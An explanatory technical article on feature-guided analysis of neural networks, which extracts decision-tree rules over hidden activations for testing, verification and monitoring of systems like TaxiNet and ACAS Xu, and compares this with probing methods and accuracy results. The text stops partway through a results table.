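# Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks for Verification and Testing

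## Why neural networks are analysed through features

Feature-guided analysis describes what a trained neural network does in terms of features. A feature is a property of an input that people can name, such as a visible runway centre line, a shadow across the tarmac or wheels on an object. Engineers use these descriptions to test a network, work out why it fails, check its inputs while it runs and, in some cases, prove that it behaves as required over a whole region of inputs. Most of the work concerns networks that process images.

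The best-known method, FGA for short, comes from researchers at NASA contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, started from a difficulty for software engineers: standard practices such as automated testing, debugging and requirements analysis rely on some high-level description of the program, and a neural network comes without one. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software usually begin with written requirements. A network learns from examples, often with no requirement behind it at all, as Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, point out. (Prophecy is also the name of their tool, which infers rules about a network from the values of its neurons.)

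### Layers and activations

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function g. Given an input x, the layer computes g(Ax + b). Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron, called its activation. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

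Bollig gives an example of a network small enough to understand from its weights. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed three hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output neuron adds the first two activations and subtracts the third. For the input (3, 2), the hidden activations are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. A little algebra shows that this network always returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights to values like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. The new network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs are close to the larger input, but that is hard to guess from the weights. Trained networks resemble the second example, except that they can have millions of weights.

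For a network f, f_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for input x. In the first example, f₁(3, 2) = (1, 2, 0).

Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers, whose neurons each respond to a small patch of the picture, and end with dense layers, whose neurons each take in all the outputs of the previous layer. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, follow a common view in splitting such a network into an encoder, which extracts features from the pixels, and a head, which computes an answer from those features. The same view explains why Prophecy's users typically collect activations from the dense layers close to the output. This view is a generalisation from experience, and nothing in the definition of a layer requires any neuron or group of neurons to correspond to a shadow or a wheel. Mangal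 and colleagues warn that a network may entangle several concepts, so that no direction in activation space corresponds to just one of them.

### Testing, verification and monitoring

Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected behaviour, so it provides evidence only about those inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that became the standard example in the field, shows how limited that evidence can be. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit into three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered these simulations insufficient because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, and a fault can lie between any two simulated cases.

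Verification aims at all the cases at once. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as a formula with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, proved one property for 42 networks in a total of 28,156 seconds, a little under eight hours. It found a counterexample to another property, an input on which the network disagreed with the old lookup table. It ran out of time on a third, so that property was neither proved nor disproved.

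Those networks had 300 hidden neurons each, tiny by the standards of image processing. Solvers have improved much since, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call it an open problem. The competition awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for a timeout, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that a guarantee proved for exact numbers need not hold for rounded ones.

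Run-time monitoring, a more modest approach, checks each input, or the network's response to it, while the system is in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation. A monitor needs only a condition that a computer can evaluate quickly on one input, but it offers no assurance about how often it will raise an alarm or whether the condition is the right one to check.

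### The specification problem

Testing, verification and monitoring all depend on somebody stating what ought to hold. For ACAS Xu this is easy, because the inputs are physical quantities. One requirement, in words, is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards one's own, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues write its precondition as follows:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

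Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ is its heading relative to one's own, both in radians, and the last two variables are speeds in feet per second. A heading close to π means that the intruder is coming head-on. Together with the natural limits on speeds and angles, the precondition describes a box, a kind of region that solvers handle well, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. The networks give every advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

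TaxiNet is a network that receives a picture of a runway and estimates how far the nose of an aircraft is from the centre line, and at what angle. A sensible requirement is that if the centre line is visible, the position error is small. The limit on the error is easy to write as a formula. TaxiNet's domain experts put the tolerance at one metre for position and five degrees for heading, and both are simple inequalities. It is harder to write a formula for "the centre line is visible", which would have to be a condition on the brightness of individual pixels that is true of every picture with a centre line (worn or freshly painted, in sun or under cloud, straight ahead or off to one side) and false of every other picture.

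*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a driving network, which must not accelerate when a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane. The output condition is a single inequality on the acceleration. The input condition is much harder to write, because the input is a colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, or 691,200 numbers, and a definition of "in the same lane" in terms of those numbers would have to allow for the type and colour of the vehicle, the curve of the road, the state of the lane markings and the light. Bollig notes that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably would not need a network to recognise one.

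The usual way round this has been to verify something else. Instead of describing a meaningful set of pictures, one takes a particular picture x̂ and requires that small changes to it make only a small difference to the output:

for every x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

This property, local robustness, is precise and useful, but it covers only near-copies of one photograph. Proving it for a thousand runway pictures would not show that the network handles centre lines in general. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will encounter.

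Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and their spatial relations, which neither pixels nor hidden activations express directly. Feature-guided analysis tries to translate between the two. If one can find a condition P′ on the activations f_l(x) that holds when the centre line is present, P′ can replace the verbal condition in the requirement, giving P′(f_l(x)) ⇒ Q(f(x)), which a solver can check. The value of that check depends on how faithfully P′ tracks the centre line. A solver cannot determine this, because there is no formula for a centre line to compare P′ with, so assessing it requires images labelled by people and a way of counting errors.

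### Precision and recall

A feature rule has the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the feature is present" (or absent). For a rule about presence, a true positive (TP) is an input that satisfies the rule and has the feature. A false positive (FP) satisfies the rule without having the feature, and a false negative (FN) has the feature but does not satisfy the rule. The two standard measures are

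precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates precision and recall with 7,203 images, of which 4,000 have the feature. In the example, 2,931 images satisfy a rule, and 2,900 of them have the feature while 31 do not. The rule's precision is 2,900 / 2,931, or 98.94%. Its recall is 2,900 / 4,000, or 72.5%, because it misses 1,100 images that have the feature.

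Precision and recall need to be read together. In this example, a rule that every image satisfied would have 100% recall but only about 56% precision, which is the share of images with the feature. A rule that correctly identified a single image would have 100% precision but be useless, because it would miss every other image with the feature. A monitor that accepts images when a rule signals a visible centre line will accept many without one if the rule has low precision, and reject many with one if it has low recall.

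### Decision trees and pure leaves

FGA finds its rules with decision trees, an old technique that takes little compute. A tree sorts examples by a series of conditions, each comparing a single variable with a threshold. In FGA, the examples are images, the variables are neuron activations, and each image is labelled "present" or "absent".

*Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the training procedure. The procedure considers pairs of a variable j and a threshold t. Each pair sends the examples with x_j ≤ t to the left and the rest to the right. The procedure keeps the pair that leaves the two groups least mixed, then repeats the search inside each group. One measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, which for two labels equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples with the feature. It is zero when all the labels agree and reaches its maximum,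 0.5, at an even split.

Suppose 50 of 100 images contain a shadow, giving an impurity of 0.5. A threshold on some neuron sends 40 of the shadow images to the left and everything else to the right. The left group has an impurity of 0, and the right group, with 10 shadow images out of 60, has an impurity of about 0.28. The average weighted by group size is about 0.17, well below the original 0.5, and the procedure goes on to split the right group. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step without looking ahead, so the finished tree may not be the best possible.

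The end points of the tree are its leaves, and a leaf is pure if all the training examples in it have the same label. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study of FGA by Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), shows a sample tree. One of its leaves contains the images on which neuron 15 of layer 2 has a value of at most 0.68 and neuron 9 of the same layer has a value of at most 0.34. All 212 images in this leaf have the feature, so FGA turns the path to it into a rule with a support of 212, where support is the number of examples behind a rule. FGA discards another leaf because it is not pure, even though 66 of its 69 images have the feature.

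Each condition on the path bounds one neuron, so the path describes a box in the space of activations, the same kind of region as the ACAS Xu precondition. The corresponding region in the space of images is much less regular. Gopinath and colleagues describe it in the Prophecy paper as a union of convex pieces.

Purity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a rule from a pure leaf has 100% precision on the training examples by construction, even if the labels are noise. According to the manual, trees overfit when there are many variables and few examples, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Both risks apply here, since TaxiNet's largest dense layer has 100 neurons and FGA used 450 labelled images, setting aside half for validation. Precision on images not used to train the tree is therefore the measure that matters.

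### Where the features come from

People can supply the features by labelling images, as in FGA, where a decision tree then finds the activations that go with each label. A vision-language model, which places images and text in one shared vector space, can replace most of this labelling, so that an engineer defines a feature by writing "wheels" or "metallic". Other methods search the hidden activations for structure without labels, and the features they find may not have names. Features can also come from the input image, without examining the inside of the network.

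"Feature-guided" has meant two different things. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017; conference version 2018) uses image keypoints as features. These are distinctive light or dark spots that a standard algorithm finds without any knowledge of the network. In the 2023 work on FGA, features are conditions on activations inside the network. A rule over activations is a claim about the network and can be wrong, whereas a keypoint exists whether or not the network responds to it.

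## Turning hidden-layer activations into feature rules

FGA starts with a trained network, one of its layers and a small set of images that people have labelled for a single feature, such as "shadow present" or "shadow absent". It runs each image through the network up to that layer and records the layer's activations in a table, with a row for each image, a column for each neuron and a last column for the label. FGA then trains a decision tree to predict the label from the activations alone.

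FGA turns the paths to pure leaves into rules and ranks the rules by support. Engineers then measure the precision and recall of the top rules on labelled images held back from training. Each feature gets its own tree, so the rules can detect both a shadow and a centre line in the same picture. In their EFGA paper, Formica and colleagues write the procedure as a loop that builds one tree for each pair of feature and layer.

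A rule for the presence of a feature has this form:

L₁ ≤ N₁(x) ≤ U₁ and L₂ ≤ N₂(x) ≤ U₂ and … ⇒ feature present

Here N₁(x) is the activation of neuron 1 for image x, and L₁ and U₁ are its lower and upper bounds. Most sides of the box are missing because a path tests only a few neurons. One of FGA's original case studies used a layer with 798,720 neurons in YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects in road scenes. The rules from that case study that Formica and colleagues list in their replication study have between 10 and 29 conditions each. A rule can involve fewer neurons than conditions, since a path may test the same neuron more than once. In the same replication study, a 15-condition rule for the digit 1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, includes both N₃,₁ > 4.34 and N₃,₁ > 5.34, which makes the first condition redundant.

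### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, A and B, and that somebody has labelled eight runway images for shadows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | absent |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | absent |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | absent |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | present |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | present |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | present |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | absent |
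| 8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | present |

Half the images have a shadow, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. The best threshold on A is 1.9, halfway between 1.2 and 2.6. It separates images 1 to 3, which have no shadow, from the other five. Those five have an impurity of 0.32, so the weighted average for the split is 0.20. No threshold on B gives a weighted average below 0.43, so the tree splits on A. The best split of the remaining five images is at B = 1.25, which separates images 4, 5 and 6 from images 7 and 8.

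If the engineer has limited the tree to two levels, it stops there. Two of its three leaves are pure, and they give two rules, each with a support of 3:

A ≤ 1.9 ⇒ shadow absent

A > 1.9 and B > 1.25 ⇒ shadow present

FGA discards the leaf that holds images 7 and 8 because only one of them has a shadow. A new image with A = 3.4 and B = 0.6 satisfies neither rule, so FGA does not classify its shadow as either present or absent.

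Allowing a third level would close the gap, since a threshold of either 0.65 on B or 2.8 on A separates image 7 from image 8. The data give no reason to prefer either threshold, but the new image counts as having a shadow under the one on B and as having none under the one on A. Each of the resulting rules would also rest on a single image.

Some images also get no verdict when engineers keep only the best rule for each feature. The trees in Formica and colleagues' EFGA experiments had no impure leaves, so their complete sets of rules gave every image a verdict. A single rule still missed many images with the feature, which is why they proposed joining several rules. On TaxiNet, FGA's developers applied one rule for "centre line present" and one for "centre line absent" to 2,000 test images. The rule for presence covered 1,822 images and the rule for absence covered 79, which left at least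 99 with no verdict.

A rule can also cover activations far outside the range of the images that support it, and this fault is easier to overlook. For example, an image with A = 2 and B = 50 satisfies the shadow rule, although B never exceeds 2.9 in the table. This happens because a tree sets a bound only where it helps to separate labelled examples.

### One box, many regions of images

The inputs that satisfy a rule can lie in several disconnected regions, even in a tiny network. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons in its first layer, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A neuron in the second layer adds them, so its activation is the absolute value of x. The condition "this neuron exceeds 2" is a single bound, but the inputs that satisfy it form two separate regions, x < −2 and x > 2.

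Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explained why this happens in ReLU networks generally. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" if it is zero. Once we fix which earlier neurons are on and off, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or returns zero, so the activations at the chosen layer are linear functions of the input. Bounds on them are then linear inequalities, so the inputs that satisfy them form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations of n earlier neurons has its own region, often an empty one, and the rule covers the union of these regions.

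This is mostly an advantage for features, because a useful rule has to cover two photographs of a shadow even though they can differ in nearly every pixel. On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues found that conditions on all the neurons up to some layer grouped images that looked nearly identical, while conditions on a single layer grouped the same digit written in different ways. The drawback is that nobody can inspect all the pieces, and some may contain images quite unlike any that people have labelled.

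### From on/off patterns to human features

The 2019 paper is also the origin of the method, although it involved no human features. Gopinath and colleagues compared a network to an ordinary program, in which the branches taken during a run determine how the program treats its input. In a ReLU network, the pattern of on and off neurons plays a similar part. They looked for a pattern σ that guarantees a postcondition P on the output:

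for every x: σ(x) ⇒ P(f(x))

Usually P was "the predicted class is c". They found patterns in two ways. One was to take a single input, record the state of every neuron, and drop these conditions one by one as long as the solver Reluplex could confirm that the output still followed. This required a solver call at every step. The other way, which took less computation, was to run many inputs through the network, record which neurons at one layer were on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from them. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, with 384,221 inputs, the tree took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern from the fifth layer, for the advisory "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 inputs.

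On/off patterns are coarse, as an example network in the same paper shows. Its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Both neurons are on for the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3), but the network puts the two inputs in different classes, so no on/off rule at that layer can separate them. The first neuron's activation is 1 for both inputs, but the second's is 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3), so any threshold between 1 and 7 on the second neuron separates them. Gopinath and colleagues left such thresholds to future work.

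In 2023, FGA used thresholds on real values and replaced the output class with a human-understandable feature. The current version of Prophecy supports both kinds of condition, and Gopinath and colleagues describe a setting where users supply their own labels for any property they want to predict. The tool stores each rule as a list of neurons, the conditions on them and the rule's support.

When the postcondition P is a predicted class, the labels come from the network's own output, and a solver can try to prove the rule because both halves are about the network. Changing P to "shadow present" makes that half about the picture, so the evidence for the rule is only as good as the labels that people supply.

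### What the engineer has to choose

Early layers are close to the pixels and wide, and wider layers carry a greater risk of overfitting. Gopinath and colleagues tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large vision-language model, with 263,168 activations for each of 497 images. Their rule for the images that CLIP misclassified had only three conditions. It was perfect on the training data, where it covered 21 images, but its precision on new data was 36%.

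Layers near the output have the opposite problem, because a rule there may merely restate the network's answer. In the Prophecy paper, an example rule for the digit 5 at a final layer of ten neurons requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on all the others. This is close to saying that the network's score for 5 is high and its other scores are not. Several MNIST rules in Formica and colleagues' replication study look similar. For six of the ten digits, the first condition is a lower bound on the last-layer neuron with the same number as the digit. Such rules can be very precise, but they reveal little about how the network recognises a digit.

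There may be no single right layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) studies a related method that represents each concept as a direction in activation space. It derives conditions under which the directions for the same concept disagree between layers and lead to conflicting conclusions. An engineer who tries several layers and reports only the best rule will not notice such a conflict.

FGA's developers worked with domain experts over several rounds to choose ten features for TaxiNet, including the centre line, shadows, skid marks, weather and time of day. Simulator settings and written requirements are good sources of candidate features. Even an important feature is useless if it never varies in the data. The labelled TaxiNet images all showed cloudy daytime scenes with good visibility, so no tree could learn a rule for night or fog.

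The network may also not have learned a feature that people find obvious. Formica and colleagues tested 375 groups of two, three or four MNIST digits as features. None of the groups they had chosen in advance for visual similarity ranked in the top ten for recall, and "1 or 6" did better than "6 or 9".

Most features need more values than "present" and "absent". For TaxiNet, skid marks could be dark, light or missing, and the aircraft could be to the left, to the right or on the line. Each value gets a separate rule, which leaves fewer labelled images for each one. The rule for "no skid" was based on five training images, and its precision on the validation images was zero. Position is also continuous, so someone has to decide how far off the line an aircraft must be to count as "left", and images near that boundary will be hard to label and to learn.

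For TaxiNet, FGA's developers labelled images by hand, which is slow and error-prone. For YOLOv4-Tiny, they used annotations that came with the driving dataset. Formica and colleagues also worked with microscope images of three types of lymphoma, which they cut into small patches. The dataset has a diagnosis only for each whole image, so they kept the 442,398 patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%. This is practical, but one of the networks they then analysed has the same design as the one that labelled the patches, which may explain some of the agreement between rules and labels.

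Even the decision to leave images out changes what a rule describes. The replication study removed the images that the network misclassified before training the trees, whereas the later EFGA experiments included them. Without them, a rule describes how the network represents a feature when its answer is right, which is a poor basis for studying its mistakes. (For MNIST they were at most 4% of the images, so the effect there was small.)

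### Heatmaps as a check

A rule can do well on held-out images and still detect the wrong feature. If most photographs with a shadow also have bright tarmac, a rule that detects bright tarmac will appear to detect shadows, because the held-out photographs have the same bias.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how serious this can be for linear classifiers trained on the activations of ResNet50, an image network. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier, then collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly accepted. They trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses, so it never received a picture of a horse. Over 148 concepts, these second classifiers detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of classifier also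 learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". These were linear classifiers, but a tree has no more information than they do about which of two features that occur together the label refers to.

FGA's developers used heatmaps to look for such errors. A heatmap colours the pixels that most affect the neurons in a rule. For the TaxiNet rule "centre line present", the coloured area was the centre line. For the shadow and skid rules, it was the shadow of the aircraft's nose and the skid marks. This is good evidence against the bright-tarmac explanation, at least for the pictures they examined. The rule for "centre line absent" was harder to judge because there is no place in a picture where a missing line should show up, and the developers could not tell what information the network was using.

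People largely judge heatmaps by eye. Someone who has asked for a shadow rule expects to see a shadow, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that people who choose the concept in advance are prone to confirmation bias. They propose, among other remedies, scoring the highlighted area against an outline of the object drawn by a person. FGA could adopt this wherever such outlines exist.

For a network with only a few inputs, a solver can replace the heatmap. Gopinath and colleagues took an input that satisfied a rule on an ACAS Xu network and let its values vary, freeing one more at a time and checking whether the rule still had to hold. With the distance and the two angles fixed, the rule did not depend on either aircraft's speed. Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid property, which they had not known about. The method gives a guarantee that a heatmap cannot, but it takes a lot of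 computation, and an image has far more than the five inputs used here.

### Boxes, directions and regions

FGA was not the first attempt to find human concepts in hidden activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. One collects images with and without a concept, records their activations h at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them:

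w · h + b > 0 ⇒ concept present

The vector w, the CAV, points in the direction in which the concept becomes stronger. Its main use is to measure sensitivity. If l_k(h) is the network's score for class k, then w · ∇l_k(h) is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along w. Kim and colleagues could use this to estimate, for example, how much stripes matter to a prediction of "zebra".

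A CAV requires a flat boundary that separates images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argued that there is no reason to expect such a boundary, using the example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. A good classifier has to keep the four animals apart, but it doesn't have to put the two striped ones on the same side. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (3, 3), lions near (1, 3) and cows near (3, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

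Two boxes solve the problem:

A ≤ 2 and B ≤ 2 ⇒ stripes

A > 2 and B > 2 ⇒ stripes

This is the main thing that a tree can express but a single direction cannot. However, each rule covers only one of the striped animals, so an engineer who keeps only the best rule loses about half the cases. The greedy training procedure may also have difficulty finding these boxes, because splitting at A = 2 leaves both halves as mixed as before, and the benefit appears only after the next split.

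Directions work better than trees when many neurons each contribute a little. If a feature is present whenever neuron A's activation is greater than neuron B's, the direction (1, −1) captures it exactly. A tree compares one neuron with a fixed number at each split, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of boxes, each containing few examples. With a hundred neurons instead of two, the approximation can become useless.

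Which case is more common depends on whether single neurons are meaningful units, and the evidence is mixed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite studies in which individual neurons often matched human concepts, and one that found neurons no easier to interpret than random directions. A network may also store more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, which would favour CAVs over boxes.

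Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution, the concept activation region (CAR), avoids both restrictions. It measures how close an activation is to examples with the concept and to examples without it, and draws a boundary, usually curved, between the two groups. If the measure of closeness depends only on distance, rotating the activation space doesn't change the result. FGA's boxes lack this property, because a condition on one neuron generally becomes a condition on several after a rotation.

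On handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that CARs detected concepts considerably more accurately than CAVs, especially in the later layers, which FGA also tends to use. They also used each method to estimate how often a concept occurs in each class. On the digits, the estimates' correlation with human annotations was 1.00 for CARs and 0.60 for CAVs; on the birds, it was 0.86 and 0.52. These results suggest that concepts often form several clusters, which is encouraging for trees, but they do not show that boxes fit the clusters well. In their replication study, Formica and colleagues chose not to compare FGA with CARs, arguing that the two produce different kinds of rule. That seems too cautious, because both methods accept or reject an image. One could measure precision and recall for both on the same data, as long as one also reported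 how often FGA gave no result.

Such a comparison would miss some practical advantages of boxes. A person can read a box as a short list of conditions, and a solver can work with it directly. The same is true of the single inequality behind a CAV, although it may involve every neuron in the layer. A curved region is much harder for a solver to handle.

### Present but unused

All these methods train a classifier on hidden activations, a technique known as probing. A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a feature, but not that later layers use it.

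If we added a neuron to TaxiNet that measured shadows perfectly and set all its outgoing weights to zero, a decision tree would find an excellent shadow rule using that neuron alone, even though the neuron had no influence on the output. Trained networks rarely contain exact zeros, but they can carry information that has little effect on their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causes as one of the two main challenges of probing.

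This objection applies less to the original Prophecy rules. If a solver proves that every input satisfying a pattern receives class c, the pattern is sufficient for that output. FGA rules lack this link to the output because their postcondition is a human feature.

Testing whether a network uses some information requires changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues did this for language models by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated the process on what was left until new probes could no longer predict the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the test in four steps: check that the information is present,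 remove it and see whether performance falls, compare the fall with the effect of removing the same amount of random information, and restore the information to see whether performance recovers. The random comparison matters because almost any damage to a network makes it perform somewhat worse.

According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's performance does not correlate with the importance of the property to the task. Removing a property to test its importance also has a weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this method assumes one can erase the property without disturbing anything else. It also describes an alternative, activation patching, which copies the part of the activations that encodes the property from the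 network's run on one input into its run on another. If the output shifts accordingly, the network uses that part.

Some applications of a feature rule don't require knowing whether the network uses the feature to compute its output. A rule that reliably finds pictures with shadows is useful for sorting a dataset either way, and a proof that every activation in a box leads to a small position error remains valid. The question matters when an engineer wants to explain a failure. TaxiNet made larger errors on images with shadows, but shadows may be more common at awkward angles to the runway. To test whether the shadows caused the errors, an engineer could change the neurons in the shadow rule, leave the others alone, and see whether the position estimate moves more than it does after equally large changes to random neurons. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the same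 neurons may also encode the angle, and forcing them to new values may create activations that no real picture produces. The FGA case studies do not include an experiment of this kind.

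## How accurate the rules are

FGA's developers measured the accuracy of single rules on two image datasets in 2023, and Formica and colleagues did the same on two others in 2025. In all four experiments, the researchers kept the rule with the highest recall on the images used to extract the rules and then tested it on held-out images, so the choice of rule does not inflate the results.

### Runways and road scenes

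TaxiNet's pictures come from a forward-facing camera on an aircraft's right wing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes the whole system, in which a handwritten controller turns the network's estimates of position and heading into a steering angle. The version of TaxiNet that FGA's developers studied has 24 layers, including dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons just before the output. Its average error on test images was 0.366 metres in position and 1.645 degrees in heading.

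The developers labelled 450 images from the test set. The paper gives rules for five features: the centre line, shadows, skid marks, the aircraft's position and its heading. Each value of a feature has its own rule, so there are 12 rules, each with two to seven conditions.

Several of these rules worked well. "Shadow absent" found every held-out image without a shadow, and its precision was 97%. "Position left" had 100% precision and found 75.2% of the images in which the aircraft was to the left of the line. But the rule for an aircraft on the line had a precision of 13.5%, and "no skid" scored zero on both measures. Only five of the extraction images had no skid marks, and the rule's recall of 60% on them means that it covered just three. (Formica and colleagues write that five images satisfied the rule, but in the original table five is the number of images with that label.)

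The rule for "heading towards" failed even though it was learned from 102 examples. It found 83% of them but only 16.5% of the held-out ones, with a precision of 73.9%. The feature itself may be hard to learn. If "towards" refers to the centre line, an aircraft to the left of the line has to point right to head towards it, and an aircraft to the right has to point left, so neither the side nor the direction of the nose predicts the label alone. A greedy tree can easily miss such a combination, as with the tigers and zebras.

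The other case study used YOLOv4-Tiny, a 37-layer network. The developers trained it themselves on nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 photographs taken from cars in real cities. Each object in nuImages has one of 23 class labels and often has attributes such as "moving" or "parked". The developers used 2,000 images to extract rules from the activations of layer 28, which has 798,720 neurons, and validated the rules on another 2,000 images. They published eight rules, for the presence and absence of vehicles, parked vehicles, pedestrians and moving pedestrians.

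These rules had an average precision of 74.25% and an average recall of 32.13%. The developers' text gives a precision range of 69% to 74%, but their table also lists 77% for "pedestrian absent" and 91% for "vehicle present". The rules have 10 to 25 conditions each. The replication study lists 29 for one rule, which seems to be a copying error, since the original table lists 19.

All eight rules were perfect on the extraction images, yet about a quarter of the new images that satisfied them did not have the feature. The size of the layer helps to explain this. Suppose that one branch of the tree has ten images left, five with the feature and five without. If we sort them by the activation of a neuron unrelated to the feature, the labels can fall in 252 different orders. A single threshold separates the labels perfectly in two of these, so the chance of a perfect split by luck is 1 in 126.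 We would expect fewer than one such split among the 100 neurons of TaxiNet's largest dense layer, but more than 6,000 among the 798,720 neurons of this layer. Even with 20 images, ten of each kind, we would expect about nine in this layer. A tree that searches a layer this wide can therefore nearly always complete a pure leaf, even if the last few conditions have nothing to do with pedestrians.

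The low recall may have another cause. A layer of this size probably has separate neurons for different parts of the picture. If so, a neuron that responds to a pedestrian on the left does not respond to one on the right, and a single box cannot easily cover both cases.

### Digits and lymphomas

Formica and colleagues wanted to know whether these results would hold elsewhere, but they could not start by repeating the original experiments. Boeing owns the TaxiNet data and does not publish them. FGA's developers had not released their code, their trained version of YOLOv4-Tiny, its training settings or a list of the 4,000 photographs they had used. Formica and colleagues therefore rewrote FGA by adapting Prophecy and applied it to new networks and data, so no outside team has checked the TaxiNet and YOLOv4-Tiny figures. The Association for Computing Machinery calls this kind of study, by a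 different team with a different set-up, a replication.

One of the new datasets was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Formica and colleagues defined 14 features: the ten digits, "2 or 7", "6 or 9", "1, 4 or 7" (digits with a straight line) and "0, 6, 8 or 9" (digits with a circle). They downloaded their main network pre-trained. It has two convolutional layers and two dense layers, with 128 and 10 neurons in the dense layers.

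The other dataset consists of 374 microscope images of stained tissue. According to *A Novel Multispace Image Reconstruction Method for Pathological Image Classification*, the images show three major types of malignant small B-cell lymphoma: chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), follicular lymphoma (FL) and mantle cell lymphoma (MCL). Formica and colleagues took their networks and image preparation method from *Deep learning for digital pathology image analysis* (Janowczyk and Madabhushi, 2016). They cut each image into 1,376 patches of 36 by 36 pixels and used six features: the three types and the three possible pairs, such as "CLL or FL".

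The table gives the results on held-out images for all four datasets. Each average counts every rule equally, however many images it covers.

| Dataset | Rules | Average precision | Range | Average recall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 12 | 76.65% | 0–100% | 61.88% | 0–100% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 8 | 74.25% | 69–91% | 32.13% | 20–59% |
| MNIST | 14 | 99.63% | 98.66–100% | 60.30% | 28.73–90.17% |
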